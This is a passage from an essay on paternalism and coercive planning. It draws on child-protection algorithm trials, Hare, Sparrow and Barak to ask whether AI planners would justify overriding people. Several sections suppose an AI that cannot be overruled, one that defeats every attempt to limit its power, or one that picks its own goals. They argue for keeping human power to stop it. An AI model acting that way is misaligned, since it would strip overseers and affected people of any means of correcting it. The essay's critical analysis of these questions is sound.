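In a simulated fuel shortage, the ordinary market left 78% of essential demand unmet and the planner left 8%. Missing firms alone could explain much of that gap, because two-fifths of the simulated industries had no producers. A real market would attract new producers to those industries unless something kept them out.

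The fixed zero for rights is the most important flaw for the history of overrides. Assuming that moving people did them no wrong would also make Tanzania's planners look much better. The simulation does show that a computer can balance a large plan from imperfect data, which some critics of planning used to doubt, but it doesn't include people who refuse to go along with the plan.

### An algorithm in child protection

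Real programs provide better evidence about what AI adds. Child protection is a useful case because officials already override parents, and hospital records can show whether children come to harm. The aim is to protect children from other people, so overriding the parents is not paternalism towards them.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial run in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers meet there each weekday to decide which reported families to investigate, and they choose about 30%. For families picked at random, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child, which predicted how likely officials were to place the child in foster care within two years. The score summarized the family's history with the agency and left out the new report, which the workers heard for themselves. They were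 free to ignore the score, but they looked at it in at least 73% of cases.

The trial covered 4,681 children. Those whose teams could see the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 0.13 per child compared with 0.17. This difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower, which just met that standard.

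Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. The teams did not investigate more families overall, or more of the families with high scores, so they seem to have picked better among families with similar scores. Their notes suggest this was because the workers, with the family's history already summarized, talked more about what had changed recently and who had custody.

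The score alone never decided a family's case, because state law requires the agency to investigate some reports whatever the family's history. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that children whom the workers had investigated but whose scores were too low for selection would have been no worse off without the visit. Even so, the algorithm alone did no better than the workers who could see the score. Under the algorithm, the agency would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income families than the workers did on their own.

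*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes another trial, which found a different kind of benefit. It covered 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors saw a risk score alongside the usual records. Children with the highest predicted risk became more likely to enter foster care or receive services, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Some of that fall may have happened because children in foster care no longer lived with the parents who had been reported.

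These trials support the knowledge explanation. The officials used the same powers better when they had a good summary of the facts. But the Colorado algorithm was trained on the agency's own past removals, so it could predict removals accurately and still repeat the agency's mistakes. An algorithm trained on Canada's residential-school files, with their many doubtful findings of neglect, might have predicted very well which children officials would take next. Grimon and Mills could check the Colorado score against hospital records, which the agency did not write, but they had no way to measure how an investigation affects a family that has done nothing wrong.

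### When people respond to the plan

A prediction about people can change what they do. If officials use a forecast of the harvest to set next year's grain quota, farmers have a reason to make the harvest look small. Computer scientists call this performative prediction. Call the plan *q*, and let *D*(*q*) be the pattern of behaviour that follows once the plan is in force. If ℓ(*z*, *q*) is the loss when people do *z* under plan *q*, the planner should choose *q* to minimize the average loss

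*L*(*q*) = E[ℓ(*z*, *q*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*q*).

A plan affects both how bad each outcome is and which outcomes happen. A planner who relies on old data is using people's behaviour under the last plan, and so leaves out how the new plan would change it.

Suppose a village would sell 100 tonnes of grain without a quota, but its farmers hold back half a tonne for every tonne of quota. A planner who sets each year's quota at the previous year's sales starts with a quota of 100 and gets 50. The next year's quota of 50 brings in 75, and the following year's quota of 75 brings in 62.5. Eventually both quota and sales settle near 67. The planner's forecast is then right every year, so the planner sees no error to correct, even though the village sells a third less than it would without a quota.

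A capable AI could learn how people respond instead of taking their behaviour as fixed. It could try different quotas in a few villages, find that sales rise as the quota falls, and recommend abolishing it. Better knowledge would then solve the problem by leading planners to end the override. The same reasoning might have led a well-informed planner to offer Indian parents vaccines and keep sterilization voluntary.

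Small trials help less when the plan is large or permanent. Planners can't, for example, flood a tenth of a valley to find out how its people will respond to losing the rest. Some reactions are also slow, and a three-year pilot would have missed the lasting distrust that the sleeping sickness teams left in Central Africa. An AI could learn from that history and make a good guess about the next program, but the people most likely to suffer if the guess was wrong would have had no part in making it.

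### When honest answers cost something

People also have reasons to lie to a planner. A village that reports good soil may get a higher quota, and a family that admits it could manage in a flat may have to move to one. In one test, Fernández Salguero's simulation had 1,500 agents with different needs exaggerate by 15% to 140%, and penalized reports that strayed too far from an auditor's estimate. The audit caught 91% of the lies, and exaggerating left the agents worse off on average.

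The result is weaker than it sounds. The penalty was deliberately steep. Nobody could bribe the auditor, and its estimate of what everyone needed was usually close to the truth. A planner who already had such an estimate would hardly need to ask people. All the agents also lied at once, which changes what each one gains from lying, and the program did not search for the most profitable lie.

But an AI might come close to such an estimate for some things. It could compare a harvest report with satellite images, fertilizer sales and the number of lorries on the road. In 1958 that would have exposed China's false grain figures within weeks, and the AI would have had no career to lose by reporting them. Economists have also designed payment rules, called Groves mechanisms, that charge each person for the cost their report imposes on others. Under certain conditions, everyone then does best by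 telling the truth. An AI could apply these rules to millions of people.

This argument is strong where someone can check the facts but weaker for preferences, since no satellite can measure how much a woman would mind leaving her village. If a planner asks her, she knows that her answer may affect whether she has to go, so even an honest planner can't treat it as a neutral measurement. Inferring her preferences from what she does would require watching her closely, and a government that can catch every lie can also find everyone who has quietly avoided its plan. Tanzania's farmers limited the damage from villagization partly through such avoidance.

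### Who chooses the goal

Facts about what a plan will do don't settle what it should aim for. In the planning simulation, someone had to decide how much corruption was as bad as a given shortage of food. Fernández Salguero drew 25 sets of weights partly at random, so that no single opinion would decide the result, and the planner won under all of them. But the modeller still chose what to count and on what scale. In any weighted sum, a large enough gain in output can also make up for a violation of rights. Someone who thinks no amount of grain justifies dragging a family from its house rejects any such sum.

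An AI could answer much of this objection by taking its goals from the people concerned. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for AI that helps people to flourish, distinguishes "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". In consented guidance, a user authorizes an AI to help her keep to her own longer-term aims, such as drinking less. In technocratic imposition, someone else defines or enforces the aims for her. Only imposition is an override, and a good AI could make much of it unnecessary. It could also search for plans that nearly everybody prefers and that a human official might never think of.

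For some decisions there is no such plan. A dam either floods the valley or it doesn't, and the families who live there may not want what the city downstream wants. Somebody then has to decide whether a majority is enough, and whether people who would lose their homes should count for more. An AI can predict what will happen under each voting rule, but it can't determine from those predictions which rule is fair, so if it chooses one, it is setting the goal itself.

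### A planner nobody can overrule

Many of the planners resisted correction for ordinary human reasons. Charles Davenport's research centre depended on his theory of heredity, and China's birth-control agency rejected its own surveys. A well-meaning AI would have no salary or reputation to protect. It could publish its predictions in advance, read every complaint, notice a failure within days and reverse the policy the same day. If it worked as intended, it would correct factual mistakes far better than any of those planners did.

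An AI would have more trouble with a mistake about what counts as success. Canadian officials saw the decline of Indigenous languages as progress, and an AI with that goal would take a faster decline as evidence that the residential schools were working. More data would not reveal the mistake, because the AI would judge the data by the same goal. It would be much better to design an AI to be unsure of its goals and ask people to correct it. But that correction is reliable only if people can stop the AI when it is confident that they are wrong.

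Letting people overrule a planner can also do harm. Massachusetts voters repealed a seat-belt law that was probably saving lives, and people would sometimes stop an AI that was right. The case for keeping the power to overrule is strongest when a mistake would be permanent and nobody has an independent measure of success. It would be weaker if the AI had a long record of good decisions that people had been able to check.

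### Would it matter if the AI were always kind?

Most of these objections are that a plan would do less good than the planner hoped, because people might misreport, react badly or fail to correct a mistake. An AI that could avoid all of these problems would remove those objections. The objection about choosing the goal would partly remain, because people may care about making the choice as well as about what they get.

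In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow raises an objection based on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom. In that theory, you are unfree if someone can interfere in your choices without having to take account of your interests, even if they never interfere. "The pets of kind owners are still pets," Sparrow writes. A dog may be free to roam the house, but only as long as its owner allows it.

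Sparrow argues that people could be unfree under a benevolent AI even if it always took account of their interests, because power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can challenge its decisions and, in the end, resist them. Citizens can vote out or overthrow a government, but they could not do that to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, if it could defeat every attempt to limit its power.

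Sparrow also considers an AI that is certain never to turn against us. He admits that this case stretches republican ideas to their limits, but he thinks we would still be unfree, because the AI could harm us if it wanted to. We would be free only if it could not harm us, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. Permanently fixing its motives would also be dangerous if its idea of our interests differed from ours.

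Someone who understands freedom as simply being left alone won't accept this argument, because on that view an AI that could interfere but never does takes no freedom away. Others may agree that they would be less free and still choose to live under such an AI if it could cure their children. Sparrow's objection shows that perfect kindness would not restore what Sparrow means by freedom, so no improvement in the AI's knowledge or motives can answer it. The objection doesn't show that such a life would go badly. It also applies to people who control an AI that nobody else can challenge.

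Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argued against rule by benevolent AI in *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, July 2026). His main example is a passage from *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei imagined one possible future economy in which AI systems that share human values would hand out resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". Barak acknowledges that Amodei was very unsure about this. But he compares the arrangement to parents providing for their children and deciding what to reward, and he thinks it comes close to a benevolent dictatorship.

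In Amodei's example, if the AI systems hold all the resources, they don't have to forbid anything, because people who want a good life will learn to do whatever the systems reward. China's relocated villagers faced a milder version of this. Whether this overrides people's choices depends on what they can still do if they ignore the rewards. If everyone had a generous income that no AI could take away, extra rewards would be closer to an offer.

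Barak's argument is partly about outcomes. He credits America's survival to checks and balances, since its presidents have not all been saints or geniuses, and he doubts that a decentralized future can come from centralized means. He also points to times when governments took away freedoms because of real threats. There were Soviet spies in the McCarthy period, he says, but in hindsight the trade-off was not worth it. His other concern is that people be free to pursue happiness as they define it, and he thinks that even a model with a very good character is no substitute for a democratic process.

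The main difficulty with Barak's position is that spreading AI widely also spreads its dangers. Goldfarb, who is hopeful about decentralization, warns that it could make it easier to launch cyberattacks and build advanced weapons. If one small group could use an AI to kill millions, most people would want some authority able to stop it. Mill would have allowed that because it prevents harm to others, but it would not entitle the authority to run people's lives for their own good. Barak, who works on AI safety, accepts that the risks are real and wants safeguards, but he thinks that trying to remove every risk would take away people's liberty.

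These worries about an all-powerful AI don't apply directly to a tool like the Colorado risk score, because the social workers could ignore it and the county could stop using it. But families who disagreed with the score could not refuse an investigation on that ground, and many families the agency decided not to visit never learned that anyone had reported them.

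## How strong a rule the record supports

How sure an official should be before overriding someone depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a right override leaves a person better off by *B* than if officials had only offered advice or help, and a wrong one leaves the person worse off by *H*. If *p* is the chance that the override is right, it does good on average only if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means

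*p* > *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*).

If a mistake does a tenth as much harm as a success does good, which may be roughly true of seat belts, an official who is only 10% sure of being right can go ahead. If the harm is four times the good, the official needs to be 80% sure, and if it is 99 times the good, 99% sure.

*B* is smaller than planners tend to assume when compulsion is compared with advice and help. In Seattle, more than half of the families who got help with their search moved to better neighbourhoods voluntarily, so compulsion could have added only what the remaining families would have gained.

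### What an official's approval is worth

Nobody can observe *p* directly. Usually we know only that a planner has studied a proposal and approved it. The value of that approval depends on *b*, the share of proposed overrides that would do good; *s*, the share of good ones the planner approves; and *f*, the share of bad ones the planner approves by mistake. Among approved overrides, the share that are good is

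*bs* ÷ (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

These invented numbers illustrate the formula. Out of 100 proposals, 20 are good. The planner approves 18 of the good ones (*s* = 0.9) and 24 of the 80 bad ones (*f* = 0.3), so 18 of the 42 approved plans are good, or 43%. The planner judges most proposals of both kinds correctly, but most of the approved plans still do harm because bad proposals outnumber good ones four to one.

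A planner who approves only 5% of the bad proposals lets through four of them, so 18 of 22 approved plans are good, or 82%. If *B* is 1 and *H* is 4, the threshold is 80% and this planner just passes. Subtracting a fixed 0.1 for the distrust and resistance that force causes even when the plan is right turns the average gain into a loss. Cutting *f* to 1% makes overriding worthwhile again.

| Bad proposals approved (*f*) | Approved plans that are good | Average result per override | After a cost of 0.1 for distrust |
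|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43% | −1.86 | −1.96 |
| 5% | 82% | +0.09 | −0.01 |
| 1% | 96% | +0.79 | +0.69 |

We can't estimate *b* and *f* from history, because archives hold the plans that governments carried out and very few of the plans that officials sensibly rejected. For some kinds of program, we can estimate how the approved plans turned out. In Scudder's survey of dams, the living standards of the people who were moved rose at three dams and fell at 36, so the average gain would have to be 12 times the average loss for total gains to equal total losses.

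### What better information would change

James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian critic of Mill, thought compulsion was bad if it had a bad aim, would not achieve a good aim, or achieved a good aim at too great an expense (quoted by Gerald Dworkin in *Against Autonomy*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). The knowledge explanation is mainly about the second case. If ignorance caused most past failures, a better-informed planner should approve far fewer bad plans and might move from the top row of the table to the bottom one. The planner might also notice mistakes sooner, which would reduce *H*.

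The structural explanation predicts that some errors will remain. Suppose eight of the 80 bad proposals are bad only because the people affected don't share the planner's goal. A planner who knows every fact will reject the other 72 but approve these eight along with all 20 good proposals, because the eight succeed by the planner's standard. Then 20 of the 28 approved plans are good, or 71%, which is below the threshold even before we count distrust. With four such proposals instead of eight, the share would be 83%, which is above the threshold, so the result depends heavily on how often planners and the people affected want different things.

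Better information also reaches the people whom officials might override. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) proposes "choice engines", AI tools that would supply missing information and help people correct for their biases while leaving the decision to them. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* objects that these tools would steer people towards choices they would not otherwise have made, even with an opt-out. That is a reasonable worry about manipulation, but people would still have a choice if they could opt out.

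If such tools work, many people who would gain from a plan will accept it voluntarily. The remaining proposals will mostly concern people who understood the advice and refused it, and fewer of those proposals are likely to be good. If only 4% are good, then even for the planner who approves just 1% of bad plans, only about 79% of approved plans will be good, and the planner will fail the test. So AI could make planners more accurate and still leave them with less reason to use force.

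### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

The average results of old programs matter even when careful analysis predicts that a particular plan will work. Planners usually compare several plans and choose the one with the highest estimated benefit. A plan can come first because it is good or because its estimate happened to be too high, so the winning estimate tends to be too high even if the estimates are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

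In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three plans are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking plan has an estimated value of 0.85 on average, so the planner expects a gain and gets nothing. The problem shrinks when the plans differ in value. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the planner picks the best plan 73% of the time and gets 0.54 less than expected on average. The original article gave this average shortfall as 0.22, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a consultant noticed a problem.

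Comparing more plans makes the disappointment larger. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts it at about two standard deviations for 30 equally good plans. For a million, it is nearly five. If an AI's errors were a fifth as large as a human planner's, but it compared a million equally good plans, its disappointment would be about 0.97 of the human's standard deviation, slightly more than that of a human who compared three. In practice plans differ in quality, so a wide search would also find better ones, and the chosen plan might still be the best available. But the planner also compares that plan with leaving people alone, and an inflated estimate makes force look better than it is.

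Smith and Winkler correct a plan's estimated benefit by moving it towards what similar plans have achieved, and they move it further when the estimate is less reliable. Suppose that past relocations left people worse off by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 between programs, and that a new plan has an estimated gain of 2. If the standard error of that estimate is also 1, the best guess is halfway between, a gain of 0.5. If the standard error is 2, the best guess is a loss of 0.4. Selection bias in the record could make the past average too low, in which case this correction would go too far.

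### Hare's two levels

Good rules can protect people from planners who overrate their own plans. The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare explained why someone who cares only about consequences should often follow a rule instead of judging each case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* describes his two levels of moral thinking. At the critical level, an "archangel" works out which action would best satisfy people's preferences. At the intuitive level, a "prole" follows fairly simple principles that critical thinking has approved. Hare meant these as roles that everyone plays at different times.

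A principle therefore has two kinds of value. Its observance utility is the good that comes from people doing what it requires, and its acceptance utility is roughly the good that comes from people trying to. A rule that allowed adultery when a marriage was already breaking up might do more good than a flat ban if everyone applied it correctly. But someone who wanted an affair could easily persuade himself that his marriage was finished, so the flat ban may work better in practice.

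The principle "override people whenever it will do them good" has high observance utility, since anyone who follows it perfectly never does harm. Its acceptance utility depends on what planners, including Albert Rose and Charles Davenport, do when they believe in it, so history is central to the argument. Hare imagined an island where a benevolent elite ran slave plantations for everyone's good, and admitted that his theory could not condemn slavery there. But he thought real masters would not behave that way. *Slavery and Utilitarianism* quotes him as writing that a utilitarian has to show that slavery is wrong "through a study of history and other factual observation".

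Bernard Williams and J. L. Mackie doubted that one person could think at both levels. If I know that a rule is only a useful device, I will be tempted to drop it whenever it doesn't seem useful, which may be just when I am deceiving myself. Hare answered that a military commander can keep in mind the tactics of a battle, the aim of winning it and the general principles of war at once. That seems to overestimate what commanders can do. Governments can separate the levels more easily, because a legislature can decide at leisure which exceptions to allow, and the official facing a reluctant family then has to follow the rule.

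Medicine already works this way. Competent patients may refuse treatment even when the doctor is right about their health, as when Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions. Dworkin says it is unclear how anyone who judges by consequences can justify such an absolute right. Hare's theory suggests that the right is justified because, if doctors could treat people by force whenever they felt sure, they would do it too often, and some patients would stay away out of fear.

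Hare favoured general rules because people are ignorant and deceive themselves. An AI that was less ignorant and less prone to self-deception would need such rules less. But people would have to judge whether the AI was like that, and their judgement would be subject to the same ignorance and self-deception.

### The case for more paternalism

The philosopher Sarah Conly thinks governments override people too rarely. In *Against Autonomy*, she points out that we will grab a man's arm if he is about to drink antifreeze thinking it is a sports drink. She thinks smokers are in much the same position. Most wish they had never started. When she wrote, about 20% of American adults still smoked despite years of warnings and high prices, so she would ban cigarettes.

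Conly judges a policy's success by people's own long-term goals and counts their resentment against it. Since everyone reasons badly at times, she sees no case for giving one group power over the rest, and wants elected governments to make the rules. These conditions would have ruled out the residential schools and most of the sterilization programs. But she also calls the dangers of paternalism "typically overstated" and expects paternalistic laws to help far more than they hurt. Her expectation looks right for seat belt laws but wrong for most of the programs that moved people or operated on them.

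According to Cohen's review of *In Our Best Interest*, Jason Hanna argues that there is "nothing distinctively objectionable about paternalism". He thinks that if an action would serve someone's interests, that is always a reason in its favour, and that complaints about governments abusing paternalistic power are really complaints about inept paternalism. On his view, American drug laws that treat Black people unfairly need a fairer design. He may be right about what counts as a reason, but a rule for governments has to take account of the paternalism they are likely to practise. Ineptitude is part of what *f* measures.

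Andrew Cohen makes a different objection, that some people prefer a world where they are free to run their own lives, even badly. A consequentialist can weigh this preference against the benefits of overriding their choices. But Cohen's reasonable objector would say that benefits she never agreed to shouldn't count at all, and no historical evidence could settle whether she is right.

Dworkin also raises a practical problem: a law against risky behaviour needs penalties, so the state ends up fining or jailing the people it set out to protect. Conly would punish cigarette manufacturers instead of smokers. This helps, though a manufacturer can still object to going to prison for selling adults something they wanted.

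The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman make the most detailed case on the other side. In *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics* (2021), they reply to Cass Sunstein, who had argued that governments could find out what well-informed, unbiased people choose and, where necessary, require it. They list seven kinds of knowledge that such a government would need, and their examples show how easy it is to get one wrong:

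- A dieter who eats dessert only at weekends may look weak-willed to an observer while keeping exactly to her plan.
- Someone who is both impatient and overconfident may work about the right amount, because one bias offsets the other. If a policy cures only the overconfidence, he may do too little.
- In one American sample, 29% of people gave too much weight to having money now, but 37% gave too much weight to having it later. Forced saving could make things worse for many in the larger group.

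Rizzo and Whitman conclude that a mandate needs stronger evidence than a nudge, because people it doesn't suit can't opt out. But they admit that their argument rests mostly on what policymakers don't know. In *Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2010), they accept that policymakers with all the relevant information could improve people's lives by those people's own standards. AI might supply much of that information. It could, for instance, set a different savings rate for each person, which no legislature could do.

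One gap would be much harder for AI to fill. If a woman makes patient plans on Monday and impatient choices on Friday, a perfect record of her behaviour will contain both but won't show which expresses what she really wants, and she may not have decided. A planner who picks the Monday plans is adding a value judgement, as the patient planners did in Cologne.

Rizzo and Whitman may also set the bar too high. Bryan Caplan, who admires their work, objects in Econlib's *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Part 5* that they never name a definite example of irrational behaviour, so their view is almost impossible to disprove. He prefers a strong presumption against coercion that a large enough net benefit can override. His rule fits the evidence better because some paternalistic laws plainly work.

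### Does AI belong with past planners?

Someone could accept all this about human planners but deny that it applies to AI, which has no career to protect and can read far more than any official. If past planners failed because they lacked those advantages, their failure rate is the wrong starting point for estimating how often AI would fail.

The usual answer is that past planners also thought they were different. Song Jian had a computer when hardly anyone in China did, and Lange thought computers had settled the argument over central planning. Some people now hope that large data sets will let governments nudge people accurately. Devereaux (2019), in *The Nudge Wars*, compares this hope with those of the socialist economist H. D. Dickinson and finds that problems of knowledge remain.

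This answer is weaker than it seems. If good and bad planners are equally likely to claim that they are different, the claim is no evidence either way, but it can still be true. The first doctors with a working smallpox vaccine also said they had something better than earlier remedies, and people could tell they were right by counting who caught smallpox.

An AI would have to earn an exception in the same way, and the record it needed would depend on the stakes. In the example with a threshold of 82%, 16 successful overrides in a row would give us 95% confidence that the AI's success rate met the threshold, while a threshold of 99% would require 299 in a row. The cases would have to resemble the new one, and somebody other than the AI's operators would have to judge the results. An AI could build such a record with reminders about medicine, but hardly with decisions about dams.

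An AI could build part of this record without forcing anybody. It could publish predictions of how people will fare if they take its advice and if they refuse it. If the people who refused kept turning out worse off by their own account, as predicted, the case for giving the AI more authority would be stronger. This test would not show how people respond to being forced.

AI may be far better informed than past planners, but officials or companies would still choose its goals and decide when to enforce its advice. Sunstein (2025), in *Brave New World?*, is hopeful about choice engines but warns that ill-informed or self-interested people might use them for their own ends. The past failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how often an AI would get facts wrong, but a better guide to mistakes about whose goals to pursue. If every district relied on the same AI, they could also all make the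 same mistake at once, leaving no unaffected district for comparison.

### A rule that depends on the stakes

A ban on all paternalistic laws would be too strong. With a cheap measure that people can avoid or repeal, such as fortified flour, a planner who is right only 43% of the time can still do some good on average. This requires that a mistake do less than three-quarters as much harm as a success does good, and that it cause little distrust. Lawmakers who have to live under such rules can reasonably weigh them one at a time.

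Operations and forced moves are different, because a mistake can do many times more harm than a success would do good, and nobody can reverse it. No planner, however confident, has shown the accuracy such cases require. For competent adults who know the facts and still refuse, the record supports a flat rule against overriding them for their own good, with no exception that the planner can invoke. This rule will leave some people worse off, including a few patients who would have thanked the surgeon later. The rule doesn't cover the man with the antifreeze, because he doesn't know what is in the glass.

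Young children can't have the same right to refuse as adults, because somebody has to choose for them. An official who wants to take that choice from their parents should have to prove serious harm to the child, with evidence that the parents can challenge in court. Under this rule, Canadian officials would have had to prove such harm separately for each of the about 150,000 Indigenous children sent to residential schools.
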